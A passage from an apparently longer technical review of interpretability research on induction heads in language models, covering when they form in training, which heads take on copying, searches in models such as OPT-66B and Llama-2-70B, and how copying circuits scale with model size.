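Heads can also become important after the phase change. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tracked seven Pythia models across eight snapshots each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in every model. Function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples, appeared at around step 16,000 and kept growing stronger until the end of training. Accuracy on tasks learned from examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared and continued to rise gradually. How a model uses context can evidently change long after the phase change, even if the fall in loss between two positions stays the same. Olsson and colleagues accordingly consider their case stronger for the moment of the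 phase change than for the end of training.

### Predicting when the heads form

Studies differ widely in how many tokens a model trains on before induction heads appear. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider traced much of this variation to two training settings. The batch size B is the number of text sequences processed per parameter update, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each sequence.

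The team trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters and added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion. For each model, it plotted the highest prefix matching score of any head over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the first bend as the onset. Across 35 models, the number of updates U before the onset roughly follows

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

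For Pythia, which has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, the formula predicts that copying heads start to form after about 390 updates. Each update covers 2.1 million tokens, so this is about 0.8 billion tokens. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the formula predicts about 2,800 updates, but only 46 million tokens. With larger batches, the heads start to form after fewer updates but more tokens.

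*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examines two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, in more detail, using 22 snapshots of each. Both were in the middle of forming induction heads at step 512, which is consistent with an onset near step 390. This isn't an independent test of the formula, because Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia models to fit it.

The reported correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include B and C as factors and would rise together even if U were poorly predicted. For models left out of the fit, the formula explains between 77% and 93% of the variance in updates, which is a better measure of its accuracy.

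The formula also does poorly on Olsson and colleagues' models. Their small models had a context size of 8,192 and processed about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch size of about 128. The formula therefore predicts an onset below 0.4 billion tokens, but the paper reports a phase change at 1 to 3 billion. The slow rise of the learning rate may account for some of the difference, and the two teams define the timing differently. Aoyama and colleagues also warn that very long contexts may delay the formation of these heads, because the right earlier token becomes harder to find. They fitted the formula only to contexts of up to 2,048 tokens.

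Induction heads also form only when copying helps predict the training text. Using artificial text, the team varied how often a token recurs within a sequence and how reliably the same token follows it. Two-layer models formed no induction heads if either value was too low, and reliability mattered more than frequency. A name that always continues the same way is therefore better training for induction than a common word that can be followed by many different words.

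No special set of texts seems to trigger the change. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), researchers identified the training samples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. They then replaced influential samples from the period of rapid formation with influential samples from earlier or later. Influential samples from every period worked better than random ones, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the rapid-formation period. They conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs until it reaches a threshold. Aoyama and colleagues' results imply that this threshold can't be a fixed number of tokens.

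### Which heads become induction heads

The data and settings may determine when induction heads appear, but which heads become induction heads depends heavily on the starting weights. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that starts from the weights of a "donor" model. The model that started from an English-trained donor formed induction heads earlier. While it was the only one with induction heads, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 30% lower than the ordinary model's. Much of this advantage disappeared once the ordinary model formed its own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words.

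The donor also largely determined where the induction heads formed. Across three runs started from the English donor, four heads passed the induction threshold in at least one run, and three of them passed in every run. Across three runs without a donor, twelve heads passed in at least one run, but none passed in every run.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, followed this kind of inheritance inside a single model. They trained a model that began with four layers and grew in stages to 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. At each stage, they duplicated the middle four layers. Eight layers numbered 0 to 7, for example, became

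0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

The copies were identical at first and then trained separately. Under the team's schedule, the first duplication came after about 6.5 billion tokens.

The finished model has 576 heads. The twelve with the highest prefix matching scores descend from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of them come from two of those four. Those two already had high scores before the first duplication. The other two ancestors scored low at first and developed induction behaviour later. One of the two main ancestors is no longer among the top twelve, although three of its copies are.

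In this model, heads from a small network survive in a large one, but the training method starts the large network with copies of them. The comparison model, which had all 36 layers from the start, shows no such repetition across layers, so the result can't support the argument by continuity for ordinary models. Kapl and colleagues also trained only one language model of each kind, so another run might produce different relationships between the heads.

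Heads in ordinary models don't necessarily keep their roles during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. Only about a third of the heads that were in the induction circuit either when it first formed or at the end of training were in it at both times. Some of the early heads came to attend mainly to the first token of the text, and removing them no longer affected copying. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing those still affected copying. The heads that do the copying just after the phase change are therefore a poor guide to which heads do it in the finished model.

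### Whether size affects the timing

Aoyama and colleagues added model size to their formula as a third term and found no significant effect (p = 0.966). The estimated exponent is −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A tenfold larger model could therefore need anywhere from about a quarter fewer updates to a third more. Either change would be small compared with the effect of a tenfold larger batch, which cuts the number of updates by more than half.

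Induction heads also appeared at about the same step in the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, which all saw the same data in batches of the same size. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found that models of different sizes also pass through similar broader stages, in which their predictions first follow word frequencies and then longer word sequences. However, Yin and Steinhardt could have missed modest differences in timing because they had only eight snapshots per model, as could Olsson and colleagues with their doubling intervals.

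Depth did affect how early models learned one artificial task. Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers to label handwritten characters from examples in the context, with the labels reassigned in every sequence. Four-layer models learned this earlier than twelve-layer models of the same width, although nearly all eventually reached full accuracy. All used the same learning rate, which may have suited the shallower models better. It is unclear whether the delay would also occur in language tasks.

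Larger models may still form the heads at a different point in training because developers often train them with larger batches. Doubling the batch size raises the predicted number of tokens before the heads start to form by about 55%.

The answer also depends on what counts as an induction head. Aoyama and colleagues left out the OLMo models because they expected the heads to have formed before the earliest public snapshots. But Xu found no such circuit in OLMo 1B at 2 or 10 billion tokens, and first detected it at 23 billion. Xu required a head to attend to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to others, whereas Aoyama and colleagues looked for the first rise in the score, so a head could pass one test long before the other.

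OLMoE's earliest public snapshot, taken after 20 billion training tokens, already contains the circuit, so nobody outside the project can tell when it formed. There seem to be no published observations of induction heads forming in models above 13 billion parameters.

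## Searching for copying heads in models of 66 and 70 billion parameters

Researchers have also searched for copying heads in fully trained models, including some with more than 60 billion parameters. Probably the most detailed search is in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which studied OPT-66B. OPT is a series of models that Meta released as open counterparts to GPT-3, and OPT-66B was the largest public model of its type at the time. The team ran the random-token test on every head and estimated how much each head matters for ordinary language tasks, so they could check whether the heads that copy random tokens also matter for those tasks.

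OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, or 4,608 in total. The heads hold 21.7 billion parameters, and the MLP (feed-forward) layers hold another 43.4 billion.

In-context learning here means doing a task from a prompt with zero, one or five solved examples. The team used 14 tasks, none of them a copying test. Three are sets of exam-style questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), three test common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande), and eight come from SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

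### Estimating how much each head matters

The direct way to find out what a component contributes is to remove it and measure accuracy again. The team did this for each MLP layer. For 4,608 heads, 14 tasks and three kinds of prompt, it would have taken almost 200,000 evaluations, so the team estimated the importance of the heads from gradients instead:

importance of a head = average over examples of |a · g|

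Here a is the head's output, and g is the gradient of the loss on the correct answer, the rate at which that loss changes with each number in the output. The product a · g is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimate for every head.

Suppose a head's output is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1). The product is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so removing the head should lower the loss by about 0.5 nats. Although the head is harmful, its importance is still 0.5, because the formula takes the absolute value. A high score means that the head has a large effect on the answer, whether helpful or harmful.

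The estimate can also miss useful heads. It is calculated for each head with all the others still working, so if several heads do the same job, like the three previous-token heads in Singh and colleagues' model, each can look dispensable. In a model with 4,608 heads, a head with a low score may duplicate the work of others or may do nothing useful.

### Removing the least important parts

For each task and kind of prompt, the team ranked the heads by importance and removed them 10% at a time, starting with the least important, by setting their outputs to zero. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed, or roughly 3,200, leaving about 1,400. Seventy percent of the heads' 21.7 billion parameters is 15.2 billion, although the paper gives 15.7 billion.

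The MLP layers were harder to do without. With no examples in the prompt, the model could lose about 20% of them before average accuracy fell. With one or five examples, accuracy began to fall sharply after 10% were removed. Removing a single later MLP layer could raise or lower accuracy on some tasks by up to 20 percentage points.

The team then removed heads and MLP layers together:

| Examples in the prompt | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | Drop in average accuracy |
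|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

These drops understate the loss in performance, because many of the tasks offer only a few possible answers and guessing gets a good share of them right. A model that falls from 70% to 65% on a task with two options loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing. On two of the SuperGLUE tasks, accuracy without examples rose after the team removed 70% of the heads, so some individual results are probably noisy.

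Amazon Science's *Do large language models really need all those layers*, a summary by the same team, concludes that OPT-66B and "quite likely other prominent LLMs" are undertrained, meaning they were trained on too little text for their size. Another possible explanation is that the 14 tasks don't require most of what the heads do. The pruning experiments measured accuracy on short answers, and a head that helps continue a long program or keep track of characters in a novel could seem useless by that measure. The experiments also don't show whether the pruned model could still copy a repeated passage.

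### Do the tasks depend on the same heads?

Bansal and colleagues ranked heads by their importance to each task and found that the rankings for every pair of tasks were positively correlated. The weakest correlations involved ReCoRD, a reading task in which the model fills a gap in a statement about a news article. With no examples in the prompt, the ranking for ReCoRD had a correlation of only 0.13 with the rankings for COPA and Winogrande. The most important heads still overlapped heavily. Of the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, 71% were also in the top 30% for COPA, and 76% were in the top 30% for Winogrande.

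The top 30% contains about 1,380 heads. The ReCoRD and COPA rankings share about 980 of them (71%), while two unrelated rankings would share about 415 (30%). The overlap is well above chance, but 71% overstates the agreement when reported without the 30% baseline.

The overlaps are also hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.13. If heads were ordered randomly within the top 30% and within the rest, an overlap of 71% would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37, and 76% about 0.41. For the correlation to be 0.13, the tasks would have to rank heads in partly opposite orders within at least one of these groups. This is possible, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

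The team also tested whether one task's ranking could guide pruning for another. When they used ReCoRD's ranking to prune the model for COPA or Winogrande, accuracy held until half the heads were gone, but it had dropped sharply by the time 70% were gone. The remaining heads, ReCoRD's top 30%, leave out about 400 of the heads that matter most for COPA. With five examples in the prompt, this drop disappeared. With 70% of the heads gone, accuracy on ReCoRD itself was higher when the team pruned by the average ranking of all 14 tasks than by ReCoRD's own ranking, which suggests that the scores for a single task are unreliable.

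The average ranking also worked well for MathQA, a set of mathematics questions not used to compute it. It worked less well for LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. That word has often occurred earlier in the passage, so LAMBADA is among the tests in the study that are closest to copying.

The team takes the overlap to mean that a common set of heads is responsible for in-context learning. But all the tasks are in English and use similar prompts, and some heads probably matter for reading any English text. Computing the same importance scores on ordinary prose would have shown how much of the overlap is specific to in-context learning.

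### The random-token search in OPT-66B

To look for induction heads, the team used a longer version of Olsson and colleagues' test. They drew 100 random sequences of 25 to 223 different tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest 4% of the vocabulary, and repeated each sequence four times. Each token in the fourth copy has appeared three times before, so the prefix matching score adds up the attention to the tokens that followed those three occurrences. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01. Because the sequences vary in length, a head that always attends a fixed distance back can't get a high average score.

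The team measured copying separately, on random sequences without repetition, and left the copying score as a proportion instead of rescaling it to run from −1 to 1.

In OPT-66B, a few heads had high prefix matching scores, all in layer 31 or above. More heads had high copying scores, most of them in layer 41 or above. The team concludes that a sparse set of heads can do both prefix matching and copying, and calls them plausible induction heads. The paper shows the scores as heat maps without setting a threshold, so it doesn't give a count of induction heads.

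Heads that match prefixes well and heads with high copying scores may sit at different depths partly because the copying score ignores what later layers do with a head's output, which favours heads near the end of the network. In Olsson and colleagues' largest model, a head that helps with translation matches prefixes well but has a low copying score. OPT-66B may contain similar heads, so counting only the heads that score high on both measures could underestimate how many take part in copying.

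It is also unclear how OPT's heads copy. OPT adds position codes to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, so its heads could use GPT-2's position-shifting method. The search can't distinguish this method from the two-head circuit.

### Are the heads that copy also the important ones?

Bansal and colleagues compared the two sets of scores by adding up all the prefix matching scores in the model, which they call its total capacity for prefix matching. They then calculated how much of this total remains as the least important heads go:

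R(p) = total score of the heads left after removing the least important share p / total score of all heads

If a head's score were unrelated to its importance, R(p) would fall along the straight line 1 − p, and removing 40% of the heads would leave 60% of the total score. A curve above this line means the least important heads have below-average scores.

Much of the total prefix-matching score remained after the team removed the least important 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after about 40% were removed. The least important heads therefore do little prefix matching. The total copying score, however, fell quickly and steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads had a fair share of it.

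Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of their importance for the tasks, so a straight copying curve means only that copying scores and importance are unrelated. If 100 heads did all the copying and were scattered evenly through the importance ranking, each step of 10% would remove about ten of them, and the curve would be just as straight. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the curve as an almost linear fall and takes it as evidence that nearly all heads share the ability to copy. It also states, incorrectly, that Bansal and colleagues removed the heads in ascending order of copying score. With that order, a straight line would mean that all heads copy about equally well.

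Copying scores also need careful interpretation because the score is a share, so it doesn't depend on how strongly a head writes. A head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream can have a perfect score if the little it adds favours the right token. The importance estimate does depend on the size of the output, so some of the unimportant heads with good copying scores may copy accurately but too weakly to matter. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) cites the OPT-66B results as grounds for ignoring copying scores and identifying induction heads by prefix matching alone.

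Separate curves for each task show that these heads matter more for some tasks than for others. For HellaSwag and ReCoRD, the total falls more slowly at first than for OpenBookQA, so the heads that matter least for these two tasks have especially low scores. This makes sense for ReCoRD, where copying should help because the answer is a name from the article. The reason is less obvious for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description.

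Bansal and colleagues conclude that induction heads can perform "sophisticated behaviors" beyond copying and that their results support Olsson and colleagues' claims about smaller models. They found a correlation, which depth alone might produce. Heads that matter for the tasks are mostly in the middle layers, and heads with high prefix matching scores first appear at layer 31, also about the middle. If most heads in the early layers are unimportant, removing them leaves the prefix matching total almost intact, regardless of what the induction heads do. Depth could also explain the copying curve if the late layers contain many heads that copy but matter little for the tasks. Comparing heads only within the same layer would remove this problem, but the paper reports no such comparison.

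The pruning experiments don't show whether OPT-66B needs its induction heads either. The team always removed the least important heads first, and these have low prefix matching scores, so most of the likely induction heads stayed in the model until late in the pruning. Good accuracy without 70% of the heads shows that the model can manage without many other heads. To test the induction heads, the team would have had to remove them and compare the damage with the effect of removing the same number of other heads at similar depths. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* later removed high-scoring heads from a model with 20 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have done so in OPT-66B.

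Despite its title, the study also provides little evidence about how scale affects these heads. OPT comes in many sizes, but the paper and its appendix cover only the 66-billion-parameter model. The results show that OPT-66B has heads that pass the test, but not whether it has a larger or smaller share of such heads than a smaller OPT model, or whether the heads matter more in one model than in the other.

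### Llama-2-70B

A year later, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023), in *FlexModel*, searched Llama-2-70B, also from Meta, for induction heads. The search was a demonstration of FlexModel, their software package for reading and changing the internal activations of models split over several GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold, and the team ran it on four. The usual interpretability software had little support for split models, which is one reason so few searches of this kind exist.

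The test used a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. On the first half, the model can do no better on average than guess among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives a loss of about 10.4 nats. On the second half the loss falls, as it should if the model copies. Memorised text can't explain the drop, so this is clean evidence that a model of this size copies from context, although the test covers only the simplest case.

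To find the heads responsible, the team computed each head's prefix matching score, which for n = 50 is its average attention to the position 49 tokens back. The highest-scoring heads were in the middle layers, and the paper calls them candidates.

The heads that Choi and colleagues found are only candidates, since they define an induction head as one that both matches prefixes and copies, but they measured only attention. They also used a single sequence length, so a head that always attended 49 tokens back, regardless of the tokens, would have had a perfect score. Such a head is unlikely, but the test in OPT-66B would have ruled it out. The paper doesn't give the candidates' layer numbers or report removing any of them from the model. The attention patterns fit the falling loss well, but the experiment doesn't show that any particular head contributed to it.

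### Newer searches of large models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran much the same test on Llama-3-70B, with a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and four random seeds. They mainly studied abstract patterns, using prompts with two examples of a pattern such as A B A, each with different arbitrary tokens, followed by an incomplete third example. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of cases. The right answer is a token from the prompt, but the simple copying rule can't produce it, because the tokens in the third example have not occurred together before.

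To find the heads responsible, the team took a head's output from one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on another prompt with a different pattern. If the head carries the pattern, the model's answer should shift toward the first prompt's pattern. The team calls the middle-layer heads that had this effect at the end of the prompt symbolic induction heads. Most of them were not the heads that did well on random tokens, and across all heads, the scores for this effect and for random tokens had a correlation of only 0.13.

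Yang and colleagues infer that the two mechanisms use "disjoint sets of attention heads", although a few heads could do both despite a low correlation across thousands of heads. The low correlation does show that the random-token test misses most of the heads that matter in this task, even though the task ends with the model repeating a token from its context. A search like the one in OPT-66B could therefore find every head that copies repeated sequences and still miss much of what a large model uses to copy from context.

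Evidence from Qwen1.5-72B-Chat suggests that high-scoring heads matter on real documents. In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the memory that a model needs to store keys and values for every earlier position in a long text. They ranked heads by their attention on random tokens repeated four times. The top 14% by prefix matching kept access to the whole text, as did another 1% that attend to earlier copies of the current token. All other heads kept only the first four tokens, a recent stretch of at least 4,000 tokens and an average of everything in between.

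On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, the model scored 45.97 when only the selected 15% of heads had long-range access and 46.15 when all heads had it. A method that limits every head to the start and the most recent part of the text scored 22.29.

This is more than a correlation, because the team changed what the heads could read. However, the control experiment used a smaller model, apparently Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Restricting everything except the selected heads lowered a question-answering score from 46.9% to 45.5%, while exempting randomly chosen heads instead lowered it to 40.7%. The paper has no comparison with random heads for the 72-billion-parameter model. The experiment also shows only that these are the heads that need distant text, not that they use it for copying.

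### How deep in the network the heads are

Only some of these studies describe where the heads are, and they do so in different ways. The table includes Llama-2-13B, which Choi and colleagues also searched, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched two versions of the Qwen model, one for programming and one for reasoning.

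| Model | Layers | Test text | Location of high-scoring heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | Random tokens, two copies | Early layers |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | Random tokens, two copies | Middle layers |
| OPT-66B | 64 | Random tokens, four copies | Layer 31 and above |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | A passage at both ends of a long document | Almost all in the second half |

Most of the heads are in the first half of Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, and the same seems to be true of Llama-2-13B. In the three larger models, they are in the middle or later. This difference may not be due to size, since the larger models in the table come from three different families. Small models also don't fit a trend of heads moving deeper as models grow, because the heads in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models are in the last layer.

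The Llama 2 models are the only pair from one family, but Llama-2-70B uses grouped-query attention and Llama-2-13B does not. With one model of each size and no layer numbers, it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from size, attention design or chance variation between training runs.

The Qwen3 result is the hardest to compare with the others, because Zhou and colleagues tested for something slightly different. They placed the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much attention each head sent from the later copy to any part of the earlier one:

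retrieval score = average over tokens in the later copy of the total attention to the earlier copy

In the long-document test, a head that attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token would score as well as one that attends to the token after that occurrence, whereas only the second would score in the random-token test. The long-document test also involves much greater distances. The paper argues that later layers have more stable representations, which a head may need to find related text far away, so this test could favour heads in later layers than a test on 100 tokens would. However, one of the three heads that the paper uses to illustrate this behaviour is in layer 2.

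Other studies of large models add little about which layers contain induction heads. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined Yi-34B, Mixtral 8x7B and other models. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked the model a question about it and counted how often each head attended to the token that the model was about to write. They call heads that do this often "retrieval heads". These heads copy while the model generates an answer, but they don't need a repeated prefix to find the right place, so their positions would not show where induction heads are. *Induction Mosaic*, a page of heat maps, shows layer-by-layer results of the repeated-token test for about 40 open models, which allows a rough comparison by eye.

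A proper test of whether the depth of copying heads changes with model size would require running the same random sequences through every model in one family and reporting each head's layer as a fraction of the total. The OPT, Llama and Qwen families all include suitable sizes, but no such comparison that includes models above 30 billion parameters seems to have been published.

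## How many heads carry copying as models grow

The searches of models with 66 and 70 billion parameters found likely copying heads, but they don't show whether a large model spreads copying over more heads than a small one. Pruning OPT-66B didn't answer this either, because none of the tasks used tested copying directly. The answer may also depend on whether the measure is the number of copying heads or their share of all heads. Larger models usually have more heads, so the number can rise while the share falls.

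### Removing heads until copying fails

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. The copying test used 200 random sequences in which a pair of tokens, [A][B], occurs once and [A] returns at the end. Venkatesh measured the loss on [B], removed heads greedily, one at a time and most important first, and counted the removals needed to cause 80% damage. Pythia-1.4B's loss is 5.8 nats lower than chance, so 80% damage presumably means raising the loss by about 4.7 nats.

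| Model | Heads in total | Removals for 80% damage | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | No working copying found | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 28 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 6 | 0.8% |

Venkatesh concludes that copying in Pythia becomes more distributed with size. The number of copying heads rises from 22 to 28, but the larger model has 2.7 times as many heads in total, so the share of heads that copy falls by about half. In Qwen2.5, the number of copying heads rises from two to six between the two smaller models, which have the same total number of heads, and stays at six in the largest.

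The Pythia trend rests on two models, each trained once, so the difference between 22 and 28 could be chance. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters six times, changing only the random seed. The model had to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Xu's method identified four to six heads per run, in different layers, so the size of a circuit can vary by half between otherwise identical models.

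### Shared keys and values

The gap between the two families is much larger than any difference within them, and Venkatesh attributes it to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. Suppose a layer has h heads but only n sets of keys and values. Counting from zero, head i then uses set number

⌊i / r⌋, where r = h / n

and the brackets mean rounding down. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and two sets, so r is 6. Heads 0 to 5 use one set and heads 6 to 11 use the other. Every head still computes its own query and can attend to different positions, but all the heads in a group read the same values. Developers use this design to save memory. Venkatesh argues that it also forces the work of a circuit into a few shared places.

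Removing one of these shared key-value heads in Qwen2.5 disables every query head in its group. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable only six query heads, if all six belong to one group, or as many as 36, which is 10.7% of its heads, compared with 5.7% in Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen2.5-7B, six removals could disable up to 42 heads, or 5.4%, compared with 2.7% in Pythia-6.9B. The paper doesn't report how many separate groups the removals affected. Qwen2.5 may concentrate copying in fewer heads, or each removal may disable more of the model.

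The study's main task raises the same problem. In one example, Mary and John go shopping, John then hands a mango to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". The table shows how far the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one.

| Model | Lead of the right name | Removals for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 |
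| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 |

These leads are small, so a small effect can erase them. A lead of 0.41, for example, makes the right name only 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one. A single removal made the two smaller Qwen models prefer the wrong name and cut the largest model's lead by 90%. In each Qwen model, the five highest-scoring heads all belong to the same group, such as heads 6 to 10 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They appear to be one shared component counted five times.

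In both of the larger Qwen models, this component is in layer 0, the first layer. When Venkatesh removed the same component from Qwen2.5-1.5B in a test of facts such as the capital of France, accuracy fell to 1.7%. A component that both tasks depend on so heavily may do something basic that all later layers rely on. If so, removing it breaks the model in general, and the result reveals little about how the model handles names. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. A better control would be to remove other components of layer 0, or to measure the loss on ordinary text. This objection is weaker for the copying test, because the Qwen heads that attend most strongly to [B] are in the middle and later layers.

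The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as the paper acknowledges. Separating the effect of grouped-query attention from the effects of these differences would require matched models trained with and without it.

Multi-head latent attention, a more extreme form of sharing, offers some indirect evidence. In this design, all the heads in a layer derive their keys and values from one compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found five induction heads in a model of this kind with 192 heads, all five in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient for these heads to be in the same layer. That is a hypothesis about a single model, and it concerns where the heads are rather than how many there are. The five heads are 2.6% of the total, which is not an unusually small share.

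### Does Pythia-160M copy?

Venkatesh reports that Pythia-160M has no working induction heads. Its loss on [B] is 7.7 nats worse than chance, and removing up to 20 heads makes no meaningful difference. But Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found a head in the same model with a prefix matching score of 0.978, the highest among eight small models. Removing that head harmed copying more than removing any of 24 random heads.

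The studies differ on whether attention to [B] leads to a good prediction, but not on the attention itself. In Venkatesh's test, the best head in Pythia-160M puts about 67% of its attention on [B]. The prompts also differ in how much text the model can match. Venkatesh's prompts repeat a single token, [A], so the model has only a one-token match to go on. Saldaña Ulloa's prompts probably repeat a whole sequence, since the study's chance score of about 0.011 is what a head with evenly spread attention would get on some 64 random tokens repeated once. Late in the second copy, the model would have dozens of consecutive matching tokens to go on.

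Pythia-160M needs those longer matches, since it copied far better after a ten-token prefix than after a one-token prefix in Niu and colleagues' tests.

The two sets of loss figures are also consistent. Saldaña Ulloa gives Pythia-160M a copying score of −17.7, the best result of the eight. A more negative score must mean a larger gain from repetition, because only that sign produces the study's reported positive correlation of 0.57 between gain and prefix matching. If the score is a difference in nats, as it appears to be, the model's loss on new random tokens must be at least 17.7. Venkatesh's result implies a loss of about 18.5, since a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats and the model's loss is 7.7 higher. Both figures indicate that the model is confidently wrong about random text and recovers once it has seen enough repetition.

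A head can therefore attend to the right token without correcting the prediction, because it must also raise the logit of [B] enough to outweigh everything else the model has computed. Suppose the loss on [B] would be 20 nats without the head. If the head raises the logit of [B] by 5, the loss falls to about 15, which is still much worse than a uniform guess. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a related result from a search for the training texts that promote induction heads. A measure based only on matching the prefix worked less well than one that included what the head writes.

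Xu measured accuracy on single-token matches in sequences of 256 tokens. Pythia-160M's most probable token was correct for 4.7% of the matches, whereas a random guess among the roughly 9,900 tokens used would be correct for 0.01%. Removing two heads cut the model's accuracy to 0.05%. Pythia-160M therefore has a weak copying circuit even for single matches, but Venkatesh's measure can't determine its size. The measure relies on a model losing 80% of its gain over chance, and a model whose loss is already worse than chance has no such gain.

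The tests may identify different heads. The top head in Saldaña Ulloa's test is in layer 4, while the strongest head in Venkatesh's test and one of the two heads that Xu removed are in layer 8.

When Saldaña Ulloa removed each model's top head, Pythia-70M lost 12% of its gain from repetition, Pythia-160M lost 9%, and Pythia-410M lost less than 1%. The loss in Pythia-70M was no clearer than the effect of removing random heads. These results would fit larger models spreading copying over more heads, or other heads making up for a missing one. But removing the top head from the smallest GPT-2 did no harm, so a small model doesn't necessarily depend on a single head.

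Some evidence suggests that heads compensate for one another during training, too. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the induction scores of Pythia-14M's heads mostly changed in the same direction, while in Pythia-160M some heads became much weaker and others became stronger. A head count from one trained model may reflect this compensation as well as the model's size.

### Small circuits, depending on the threshold

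Xu used attention to identify copying circuits. In most of the models, a head counted as part of the circuit if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. Xu then removed all such heads together and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

| Model | Heads in total | Heads in the circuit | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
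| GPT-2 design, 124M | 144 | 3–6 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that 3 to 11 heads carry induction in models with 124 million to a billion active parameters, and that this number grows more slowly than the total number of heads. The table also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to the number of copying heads. Pythia 1B has a third as many heads as Pythia 410M and fewer copying heads, but copying heads make up a similar share of the total in both models.

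Pythia 410M is the clearest example of copying spread across many heads, in this case eleven. Removing three heads left about a quarter of its copying accuracy, and only removing all eleven reduced it to zero. Its best head attended 203 times as much to the correct token as to others, compared with 681 times in the 124-million-parameter model. One of the eleven attends mainly to the first token of the text and would seem irrelevant to copying if each head had only one label, but removing it alone halved accuracy. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) suggests that copying may be similarly spread out in a one-billion-parameter model, which has more heads per layer than its half-billion-parameter counterpart but no more layers. It also suggests that larger models may do more of the copying outside attention, but it does not test either explanation.

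But the counts depend heavily on the threshold. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads above a threshold of 50 eliminates 94% of the accuracy. Removing the six heads above 30 eliminates 99%, and removing the eleven above 10 eliminates all of it. One model can therefore produce the full range of 3 to 11. In OLMo 1B, by contrast, two heads account for almost the whole effect at any threshold.

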